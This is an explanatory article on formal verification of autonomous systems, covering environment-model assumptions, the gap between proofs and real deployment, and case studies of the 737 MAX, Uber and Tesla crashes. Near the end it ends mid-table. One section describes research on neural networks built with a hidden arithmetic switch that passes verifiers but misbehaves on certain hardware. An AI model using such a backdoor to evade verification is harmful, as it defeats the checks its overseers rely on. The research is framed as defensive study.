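# Structured abstractions in verification: checking that a model's assumptions hold in the real environment

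## What a proof against a model of the environment establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers, and researchers now apply it to machines that act in the physical world, such as cars, satellites and rescue robots. What a car does depends on its driver and the traffic as well as its program, and a verification tool can't analyze a real driver or real traffic directly. Engineers therefore write a description of the surroundings, called the *environment model*, and prove that the program meets the requirement whenever the surroundings behave as the description allows. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) depict verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of the environment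 and the property to verify, and outputs yes or no.

A model of the environment is always simpler than the real environment, and engineers often simplify it further with *assumptions*, which are statements about the world, the sensors or the machine that could be false. For example, assuming that a driver never presses both pedals at once can make a proof much easier, but the proof then applies only when that assumption holds. Research on structured abstractions, which are environment models simplified in this way, is about how to state such assumptions and how to find out whether they hold on a real road.

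### A cruise control that perceives four facts

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, wrote a small cruise control that has since become a standard example. The part that makes decisions is an *agent*, a program that chooses its actions by consulting a store of facts and goals. Programmers of such agents call the stored facts "beliefs". The word means an entry in the store, which may be wrong. Separate software turns the sensor readings into four facts, each of them true or false at any moment:

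- `safe`: it is safe for the car to accelerate
- `at_speed_limit`: the car has reached the speed limit
- `driver_brakes`: the driver is pressing the brake
- `driver_accelerates`: the driver is pressing the accelerator

If `safe` is true and the driver is touching neither pedal, the agent accelerates towards the speed limit. It brakes when `safe` becomes false or when the driver brakes. If the driver presses the accelerator, the agent accelerates only while `safe` is true.

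*Model checking* tests whether a stated property of such a program always holds by automatically exploring every state that the system can reach within a model. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the field with papers published in 1981. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, describes the core of the method as an intelligent exhaustive search. The checker starts from the initial states, follows every possible next step, marks each state it visits, and stops when no unvisited state remains. If the property fails, most checkers print a *counterexample*, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

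In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives an example small enough to check by hand. A robot has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. An obstacle and a path can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. In three of them, the robot behaves well whichever rule has priority. When both are present, giving the path rule priority makes the robot keep following the path instead of stopping. Testing obstacles and paths separately would miss this fault. Dennis reports that such faults, which arise when several things happen at once, are typical of those the method finds.

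In the cruise control example from *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), the checker runs the agent's own code unaltered and models only its surroundings. Each time the agent would query its sensors, the checker instead generates every possible subset of the four facts and follows each one as a separate branch.

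### Traces and the properties of traces

A *trace* is the sequence of events or states that occur in one run of a system. In *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) record the set of facts that are true at each step. A trace of the cruise control might begin {safe}, {safe, driver_accelerates}, {safe, at_speed_limit}. The theory treats traces as infinite because cars and controllers have no natural last step. A property is the set of traces that meet a requirement, and a system satisfies the property when every trace it can produce is in that set.

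A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified the safety property that whenever the cruise control's agent accelerates, it believes `safe`. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) checked one on a later version of the program: once the car has believed that it is safe, from any later moment it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking.

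*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions. A property P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired later. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P. A finite recording can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property, since some continuation of the recording would still satisfy the liveness property. Many requirements combine the two, such as "the car does not accelerate until it is safe, and it does become safe", and the paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline changes the classification. For example, "the car brakes within two steps" is a safety property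 because two steps without braking are enough to violate it.

A checker can decide liveness for infinite traces because the model has finitely many states. An infinite run must revisit a state, so a violation takes the form of a path into a loop on which the required event never occurs.

### Sixteen inputs or ten

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues recommend the simplest environment model, an *unstructured abstraction*, in which any combination of facts can arrive at any time. It includes no assumptions about how roads or drivers behave, so four facts that can each be true or false give 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs at every step.

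The Turing lecture calls state explosion the major problem of the field. A system of n parallel processes with m states each may have mⁿ states, and an environment that can do anything at every step adds greatly to this growth. The usual remedy is a *structured abstraction*, an environment model whose assumptions rule out some combinations or sequences of inputs. For the cruise control, Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at the same time and accelerates only when it is safe.

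The two assumptions leave 10 possible inputs. If the driver is not accelerating, neither assumption applies and the other three facts vary freely, which gives 8 inputs. If the driver is accelerating, `driver_brakes` must be false and `safe` must be true, so only `at_speed_limit` can vary, which gives 2 more.

| Assumptions in the model | Inputs at each step | Input sequences over five steps |
|---|---|---|
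| None | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| Never both pedals | 12 | 248,832 |
| Never both pedals, and accelerates only when safe | 10 | 100,000 |

The effect of leaving out six of the sixteen inputs grows with each step. The unstructured model has 1.6 times as many sequences after one step, about ten times as many after five, and about 110 times as many after ten.

These are counts of input sequences, not of the states a checker explores. Many sequences leave the program with the same beliefs and pending actions, and the checker explores onward from that state only once. In published experiments with this cruise control, the checker visited fewer than five thousand states under either kind of model. The reduction in states is smaller than the reduction in sequences.

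### The containment argument

To see why a result about generated inputs can bear on a real road, let M be the set of traces that the program can produce when the environment model supplies its inputs. Let R be the set of traces it can produce in the real environment, recorded in terms of the same facts. Let P be the property, also a set of traces.

If the program satisfies P against the model, and the model allows every behaviour of the real environment, then the program satisfies P in the real environment.

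*Proof.* Take any real trace r in R. The real environment supplied its inputs, and by hypothesis the model allows those inputs in that order, in response to those actions. The program that answered them is the same program that the checker ran. So r is also a trace of the program against the model, and r belongs to M. Model checking has established that every trace in M belongs to P. Hence r belongs to P. Since r was an arbitrary real trace, all of R lies inside P. ∎

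In symbols, R ⊆ M and M ⊆ P together imply R ⊆ P. Model checking establishes M ⊆ P. But R ⊆ M is a claim about the real world, so the engineer has to establish it by other means.

The argument applies only to properties of single traces. "The system can always be restarted", an example from the Turing lecture, is not such a property, because it concerns which futures are possible from each state. A model that allows more behaviors than the real environment might include a way to restart that the real environment lacks, in which case the proof would not carry over.

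Now suppose the model omits one real behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues imagine a version of the cruise control that crashes if the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. If the model excludes this case, the checker never supplies an input containing both facts, so it never reaches the crash and returns a correct proof. When a real driver presses both pedals, the trace of that drive belongs to R but not to M, and the step of the argument that placed r inside M fails.

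A real trace missing from the model may still satisfy P, as it would in a cruise control that copes with both pedals although nobody verified that it does, but the engineer has lost the reason for believing that the property holds. Baier and Katoen prove a converse: if every property that holds of the model also holds of the real system, then R ⊆ M. To see why, take M itself as the property. The model satisfies it trivially, so by hypothesis the real system satisfies it too, which means that R ⊆ M. So if even one real trace falls outside the model, at least one property is true of the model and false of the real system, though whether that property matters to anyone depends on the case.

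The checker's output cannot reveal the omission, because it depends only on the program, the environment model and the property. The tool would explore the same states and report the same success in a country where some drivers press both pedals as in one where no driver ever does. A counterexample could not expose the omission either, because counterexamples are traces of the model, and the model lacks the relevant trace. The output can even make a false assumption look like an improvement. Removing inputs can turn a failed verification of a trace property into a successful one but never the reverse, so an engineer who adds a false assumption sees a faster run and fewer reported errors.

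### Too much behaviour, or too little

An environment model that includes every real behaviour, and probably some unreal ones, is an *over-approximation*. One that leaves out some real behaviour and adds no unreal behaviour is an *under-approximation*. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues point out in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* that each allows only one kind of error. With an over-approximation, a proof carries over to the real system, but a counterexample may be *spurious*, meaning one the real system could never produce. With an under-approximation, counterexamples are genuine, but a proof may not hold for the real system.

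The unstructured abstraction of the cruise control readily produces spurious counterexamples. For example, the model checker cannot prove that the car eventually reaches the speed limit on a clear road with the driver touching neither pedal, because the model allows a run in which the car accelerates for ever and `at_speed_limit` never becomes true. No working car does this, but an engineer still has to read the report, recognise that the run is impossible and dismiss it, and a complicated environment produces many such reports. Seshia and colleagues expect that for a driverless car in rush-hour traffic, an over-approximate model would yield so many that verification becomes useless in practice. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Jiang, 2021) describes the same problem for computer-controlled physical systems in general, where environment models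 tend to be either too specific to cover the real variety or too abstract for a domain expert to make sense of the counterexamples.

For circuits and software, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues start with a coarse over-approximation of the design and automatically test each counterexample against the full design. If a counterexample is spurious, the tool refines the abstraction just enough to exclude it and tries again. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which existing checkers could not handle, the method needed only three refinements and uncovered a subtle error. The procedure works because the full design exists as a file that a tool can test against, and there is no such file for a human driver. When an engineer dismisses a counterexample because "no driver would do that" and adds an assumption to exclude it, the step looks like refinement, but the engineer's judgement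 has replaced the test.

Whether a structured abstraction over-approximates the world depends on whether its assumptions are true. If they are, it is a tighter over-approximation, and the containment argument holds with ten inputs as well as with sixteen. If an assumption is false, the model can include behaviour that never occurs and also exclude behaviour that does. The ten-input model still includes a car that accelerates for ever without reaching the speed limit, but it excludes a driver who presses both pedals at once. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) note in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* that researchers have recognised since the early 2000s that a model must be precise enough for effective reasoning without being so restrictive that it masks faulty behaviour.

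It is not obvious which inputs can be ruled out as unrealistic. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues first describe a simultaneous report of braking and accelerating as the sort of input that makes no physical sense, then observe that a malfunctioning sensor could send it. The agent receives only reports about the pedals, so an assumption that is true of every driver can still be false of the agent's inputs.

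### Abstract and operational guarantees

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of the assumptions that researchers make about computer-controlled physical systems, put the whole relation into one formula. They distinguish the *abstract guarantee*, a property proved of the model, from the *operational guarantee*, the same property claimed of the real system in its real surroundings. Write m for the model and x for the material used in design, such as calibration logs or training data. Write w for the real system and e for the conditions it meets in operation. A configuration u = (w, e, m, x) is all four taken together. With Ĝ for the abstract guarantee, G for the operational one and A for the assumption, the formula is

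(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds of this particular pairing of model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. The containment argument is a special case, in which A is the statement R ⊆ M.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, because no observation could contradict it. The proof shows only that the operational guarantee holds if the assumption A is true. If A is false, the guarantee may still hold by luck, but the proof no longer supports it. Li and colleagues write that such guarantees "remain abstract and disconnected from the reality".

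The A in the formula must contain everything the transfer depends on, including assumptions that nobody deliberately added to save time. The unstructured model, with all sixteen inputs, makes no assumption about drivers. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes `safe`. For this property, the containment argument needs very little, because whatever happens outside, the agent receives one of sixteen inputs, and the checker has tried them all. That is the attraction of their approach. But the property concerns the agent's beliefs, and they say that such guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. A passenger wants the car to accelerate only when the road is safe. For the proof to establish this, A must include the assumption that `safe` is true only when the road is safe.

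That statement depends on further assumptions. In their tests, a simulated environment computed `safe` from an inequality that compares where the two cars would come to rest. The inequality comes from an earlier proof about cars following one another, and it assumes a maximum acceleration, limits to how hard each car can brake, and an upper bound on reaction time. A wet road or worn brakes could falsify it without any driver doing anything unusual, and the model checker would not detect this, because the agent's sixteen inputs are the same in the rain. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues warn that in a detailed model of the world such conditions are buried in executable code, where they may not be explicit "even to the modellers".

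## How false assumptions have shown themselves in deployed systems

After a serious crash, investigators compare what the designers assumed with a recording of what happened. The accidents described below involved an airliner, a self-driving test car and a Tesla. None involved a mathematical proof. The manufacturers relied on ordinary safety analyses, in which engineers list possible failures, judge how severe each would be and test some of them, or simply on instructions to the user. These methods can go wrong in more ways than a proof can, but like proofs, they depend on assumptions about the surroundings. A further case, from research on neural networks, does involve proofs, although the researchers produced the failure on purpose.

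### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It acted in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

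Boeing's engineers used a functional hazard assessment to consider what would happen if the MCAS software acted when it should not. This certification step rates each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how strict the requirements on design, procedures and training will be. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS action in normal flight as "major", a class for remote events that might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

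That rating depended on assumptions about how the pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, lists four of these: the crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls; doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength; the pilot would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column; and the crew would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing made these assumptions for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

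Boeing put pilots in a simulator to assess the hazard. Engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that could cause the movement, such as a broken sensor. A broken sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed readings disagreed and that the altitude readings disagreed.

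Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The crew was already dealing with the stick shaker and conflicting readings when MCAS first acted. In the last six minutes or so, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, which they countered only in part, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. The crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor and appear to have used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, however, and needed constant force on the column. The flight data suggest that the crew later restored the power. MCAS acted once more, and 157 people died. According to NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, neither crew responded as Boeing and the FAA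 had expected.

Boeing tested unwanted stabiliser movement, but not in combination with everything else that the same fault would produce. A structured abstraction of the cruise control makes the same kind of omission when it allows either pedal to be pressed but never both at once. Boeing could have exposed the problem by starting the simulation with the broken sensor and letting all its effects reach the cockpit. Nobody can say how the test pilots would have responded, but Boeing would have been testing the situation that its rating was meant to cover. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany such a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for validating assumptions about pilots. The NTSB based these recommendations on preliminary accident reports, and they concern the certification process, not the conduct of the crews.

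The assumption was also worded vaguely. In its guidance, the FAA assumes that the pilot takes "immediate action", so that the extra forces do not last for "any significant duration", but neither phrase gives a number of seconds. It is therefore unclear whether a crew that reacts after eight seconds meets the assumption, so the assumption fits poorly with Li and colleagues' rule that assumptions must be falsifiable.

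### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had equipped with experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to an NTSB document quoted in Fortune (2019). The NTSB's full account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a narrower fault.

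The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal for that class and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal, but the software could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary.

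The design therefore assumed that the car's software would recognise a person crossing mid-block as a pedestrian, and keep doing so long enough to work out where the person was heading. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
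| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. From the car's speed of about 44.6 mph, a stop within those limits takes roughly 42 metres. The recorded speeds and distances put Herzberg about 48 metres ahead of the car 2.6 seconds before impact. If the software had kept her earlier positions and predicted her path correctly at that moment, it could have stopped the car with a few metres to spare. It did not place her in the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop within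 the braking limits.

Uber's second line of defence was the operator in the driver's seat. When a hazard called for harder braking than its braking limits allowed, the software delayed braking for one second, partly to guard against false alarms and partly to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

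The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its lack of measures against *automation complacency* (the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works), Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The prediction fault created a danger that Uber expected an attentive operator to remove, so the design's omission of jaywalkers does not explain the crash on its own.

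Engineers could have found the prediction fault without putting a car on the road, by giving the software the recorded track of one object crossing a street and changing the object's class at each update. Four classes over six updates give 4,096 sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all, and many would have shown the predicted path resetting while the object kept moving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

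### The Tesla in Key Largo

The crash that most resembles the cruise control example happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged, which steers within a lane and controls speed. Autopilot limited the speed on that road to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

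The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before trial, separates the agreed facts from the disputed ones. Pressing the pedal overrode the speed limit but left the steering running. About 66 seconds before the collision, the display warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed on whether pressing the pedal had disabled emergency braking.

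The ten-input model of the cruise control assumes that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. The crash shows that some drivers do, so the assumption would be false on some real roads. The agreed facts suggest that Tesla's engineers did not make this assumption, since they provided for such input by making the override a deliberate feature with its own warning.

The court record documents a different assumption. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver". Neither condition held. The software let drivers engage Autopilot on two-lane county roads, and the car's log showed that McGee repeatedly ignored warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. Drivers who did this got a strikeout, which locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the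 drive that ended in the crash. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot.

This assumption appeared in instructions to the driver, which are not evidence that drivers follow them. Simple checks of the road type against the map and the required attention against the log could have exposed the problem. After examining a larger number of Autopilot crashes, the US road safety regulator later concluded that the system's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention.

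In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal (2026) puts the award at $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had alleged three defects: drivers could use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, its monitoring of their attention was too weak, and its emergency braking covered only objects in the car's lane. Tesla (2025) argued in a motion after the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Tesla in the Eleventh Circuit. The verdict divided legal responsibility but did not establish which engineering assumption failed.

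A more recent crash may be a purer example of the pedal problem. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes a Tesla Model 3 that left a residential street and killed Martha Avila inside her house, reportedly with driver assistance engaged. A Tesla vice president wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and the car was going 73 mph. The police and the federal regulator had opened investigations when the post appeared in June 2026.

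### Proofs about exact arithmetic

The containment argument assumes that the program in operation is the one the checker examined. None of these accidents tested that assumption, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how it can fail for neural networks even when the proof is correct.

A typical proof about an image classifier establishes that small changes to a given picture never change its label. Write x\* for the picture and D for the set of all pictures within a small distance of it. Let f(x) be the list of margins by which the score of the correct label beats the score of each other label. The verifier has to prove that

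for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0

where f is a function on real numbers, computed exactly. A computer running the network uses *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and it rounds after each operation. As a result, the order of additions can change the answer. Take the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which is exactly 1. In the common double-precision format, with rounding downwards, a computer working from left to right gets 0, because the format has no room for 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1.

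Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order may vary from one run to the next. A deployed network can therefore have several possible outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues write r(x) for the set of these outputs, so that the statement that matters in operation becomes

for every x in D that the machine can represent, and every z in r(x), z ≥ 0

They prove that a verifier can be right about the first statement and wrong about the second. Even a network that only adds its inputs would be enough to show the difference.

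To find out how bad the difference could be, Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the machine running them. The sum above can serve as such a switch. It always equals 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier checks only the behaviour attached to 1. An attacker can attach harmful behaviour to 0, and it will appear only on machines that add in an order that gives 0. Every verifier the researchers tested was vulnerable to this kind of attack.

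No deployed product failed here, and an attacker needs to know a lot about the target machine. The result matters most to someone who verifies a network from a supplier they do not trust. It does show that the assumption "the deployed network computes f" can be false in a way that analyzing f, however carefully, will not reveal. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. The verifier needs a description of the target machine, including its number format and the orders in which it may add. Searching for bad inputs on the deployed network can find a failure but cannot prove there are none. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which engineers can limit the rounding error, as a possible route to proofs that hold in deployment.

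### Reliance on a person, and the problem of frequency

In all three accidents, the manufacturer relied on a person to catch the machine's errors. Suppose the software fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000 and a person misses one hazard in 100. If these failures are independent, both occur on one trip in a million. But if the person misses half of the hazards that arise when the software fails, both occur on one trip in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

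The evidence for a link between the software's failure and the person's is strongest for the 737 MAX, where a single faulty sensor set off MCAS and produced the alerts that made the problem harder to diagnose. In Tempe, the NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The link is less certain in Key Largo, where the plaintiffs' expert blamed McGee's complacency about Autopilot but conceded he might have been just as distracted without it. Validating the software and the person separately would miss this dependence, much as testing the robot's obstacle rule and path rule separately would miss the fault that appears when both apply.

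These cases are very weak evidence of how often assumptions fail. The accidents are on record because people died, and Szász and colleagues built their networks to fail. Nobody investigated the analyses whose assumptions held for decades, or most of the violations that ended harmlessly. On the flight before Lion Air 610, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, and a different crew's response also failed to match Boeing's assumptions, but they landed safely. Investigators examined that flight only because the next one crashed. McGee's 23 strikeouts likewise came to light through a lawsuit over a single collision. Studying only accidents therefore misses most violations and makes violations look deadlier than they usually are.

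The right check also looks more obvious in hindsight. Once the cause of the crash is known, it is easy to name the simulation Boeing should have run, but beforehand it was one of a great many possible simulations. To estimate how often an assumption fails, engineers need to know how many times it was violated, including harmless violations, and how many hours someone spent looking for them.

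## Writing down the assumptions and finding the weakest that suffice

An engineer can fix a vague assumption, such as Boeing's "immediate action", by choosing something measurable, setting a limit on it, and saying when the limit applies. "The pilot acts immediately" might become "the pilot counters the movement within three seconds, every time it occurs". Three seconds may be the wrong limit, but an engineer can now check it against a recording.

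Tacit assumptions are harder to deal with because there is no wording to repair. The environment model is a good place to look for them. If the model cannot produce some input or sequence of inputs, the verification relies on the assumption that the real environment never produces it, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

### Five assumptions in testable form

In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) model a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, whose design faults caused fatal overdoses. The operator presses X for X-rays or E for the much weaker electron beam, then Enter, then B to fire. The tacit assumption is that operators follow this procedure. A testable version is that in every treatment the operator presses X or E, then Enter, then B, and no other keys. An operator who selects X-rays by mistake and goes back to correct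 the choice presses X, Up, E, Enter, B, which refutes the assumption. The correction is also dangerous, because the machine may still be in X-ray mode when the beam fires, with the part that weakens the X-rays already out of the way.

The tacit assumption about sensors is usually that they work. In a paper that Li and colleagues cite as a rare explicit case, Yang and Ozay assume that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. If m is 10 and k is 2, three missing readings among ten consecutive measurements refute the assumption. A limit on the average would be much less useful, because a sensor that loses a fifth of its readings over an hour's drive might lose that entire fifth in one twelve-minute gap.

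Writing down an assumption about physical motion takes some geometry. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, considers a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second past a slower line of cars, any of which might pull out. He assumes a braking distance of 40 metres, lanes 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide, which leaves 1 metre between the sides of two cars in the middle of their lanes. The assumption that nobody pulls out suddenly then becomes a limit on the sideways speed of the two cars within braking distance, which must be less than 1 metre per second for the nearer car and 0.5 for the farther one. The self-driving car checks both limits at every sensor reading.

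Writing the numbers down also lets a reader find a mistake in them. Seshia gives the car 2 seconds to stop, but that is how long it takes to cover 40 metres without braking. Braking evenly to a stop over 40 metres takes 4 seconds, long enough for a car drifting at 0.3 metres per second to close the gap. The limit for a car near the end of the braking distance should be about 0.25 metres per second, half Seshia's figure.

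Timing assumptions often concern how closely one event can follow another. *Robustness Assurance for Systems at Scale* (Goodenough, 2011) describes a fault that appeared when call requests arrived in quick succession while a component was updating its status. The designers had assumed that a new failure would not quickly follow an automatic recovery. A testable version of this assumption would state a minimum gap between the two, such as ten seconds. Goodenough notes that the pattern was very unlikely but the number of events was large. For example, a pattern with a one-in-ten-million chance per request will occur about ten times in 100 million requests.

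When two programs interact, the order of their operations matters. Two programs that change a shared variable at the same time can corrupt it, so programmers use a *lock*, which only one program can hold at a time. The tacit assumption is that the other program uses the lock properly. A testable version is that the other program accesses the variable only after acquiring the lock and before releasing it. A log of its operations that shows an access at any other time would refute this.

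### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on computer-controlled physical systems to find out which assumptions researchers state. Of these papers, 43 concerned verification, 36 control and 25 the monitoring and protection of running systems. The team extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags in four categories. The shares below are of the 637 tags assigned, not of the 423 assumptions.

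| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The mathematical form of the model, its fit to the real machine, neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other agents, human behaviour, faults and attacks, tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Laws of motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors, and learned software that interprets their readings | 8.5% |

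Two tags, for the form of the model and its fit to the machine, make up 49.8% of the total. Tags about neural networks make up about 4%, and those about human behaviour and faults together make up about 2%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags, yet assumptions about perception supported safety less often than feasibility or performance. In the Tempe crash, safety relied on such an assumption, because the software depended on classifying a pedestrian correctly.

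The figure for people is weak evidence because the survey left out research on how humans interact with these systems. The shortage of perception assumptions is more convincing, since the survey covered the whole loop from sensing to action. But Li and colleagues warn that their broad tag for abstraction may include some assumptions about perception and neural networks. They assigned the tags by hand, two people checked only a sample, and their search favoured papers with explicit guarantees. An assumption missing from a paper may also have been cut for length or stated elsewhere by engineers.

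Their guidelines for reporting follow from the gaps. Authors should say whether a guarantee depends on the starting state and, if so, how large the set of permitted starting states is. They should state limits on sensor noise, delay and missing readings, along with minimum detection rates, and show how the result changes as those limits are relaxed. For a neural network, they should report measurable properties, such as how fast its output can change with its input. For random events, Li and colleagues recommend a guarantee of the form

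Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the random collection of the design data and Ω is the random course of a run. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible data collections would lead to a system that keeps its guarantee on at least 99% of runs.

### Computing the weakest assumption

Engineers often choose assumptions by adding them until the false alarms stop, which can rule out far more of the environment's behavior than the proof requires. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) gives an algorithm that instead computes the weakest assumption that suffices for the proof.

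Let T be the system, P a safety property and E any environment. Write E‖T for the two running together, so that actions they share happen jointly. The *weakest assumption* A is the one for which, for every E,

E ⊨ A if and only if E‖T ⊨ P

The weakest sufficient assumption A guarantees the property P and excludes no environment in which P would hold. The algorithm can also show that P holds in every environment, so no assumption is needed, or in none, so the fault is in the system itself.

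The example is small enough to work by hand. A program called Writer shares a variable with another program, which is the environment. Writer acquires a lock, enters the code that changes the variable, exits that code and releases the lock. The property to verify is that the two programs are never inside that code at the same time. The other program can also acquire the lock, release it, enter the code and exit it, and the task is to find what it must do for the property to hold.

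1. *Combine.* Join Writer, the lock and the property into one automaton, and send every violation to an error state. Hide Writer's own actions, which the other program cannot control. What remains depends on whether the other program holds the lock and whether it is inside, which gives four states plus the error state.
2. *Propagate errors backwards.* Suppose the other program is inside without the lock. Writer can now take the lock and enter, and the other program can do nothing to prevent it. This state therefore counts as an error too.
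3. *Remove ambiguity.* If the same sequence of the other program's actions might or might not end in an error, treat it as an error, because the other program cannot guarantee the safe outcome.
4. *Complete and delete.* Some actions never occur, because the lock would refuse them. Leave those unrestricted. Then delete the error state and every transition into it.

Three states survive, and they make up the assumption:

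| Other program's state | Acquire | Release | Enter | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, without the lock | Outside, with the lock | Never occurs | Forbidden | Forbidden |
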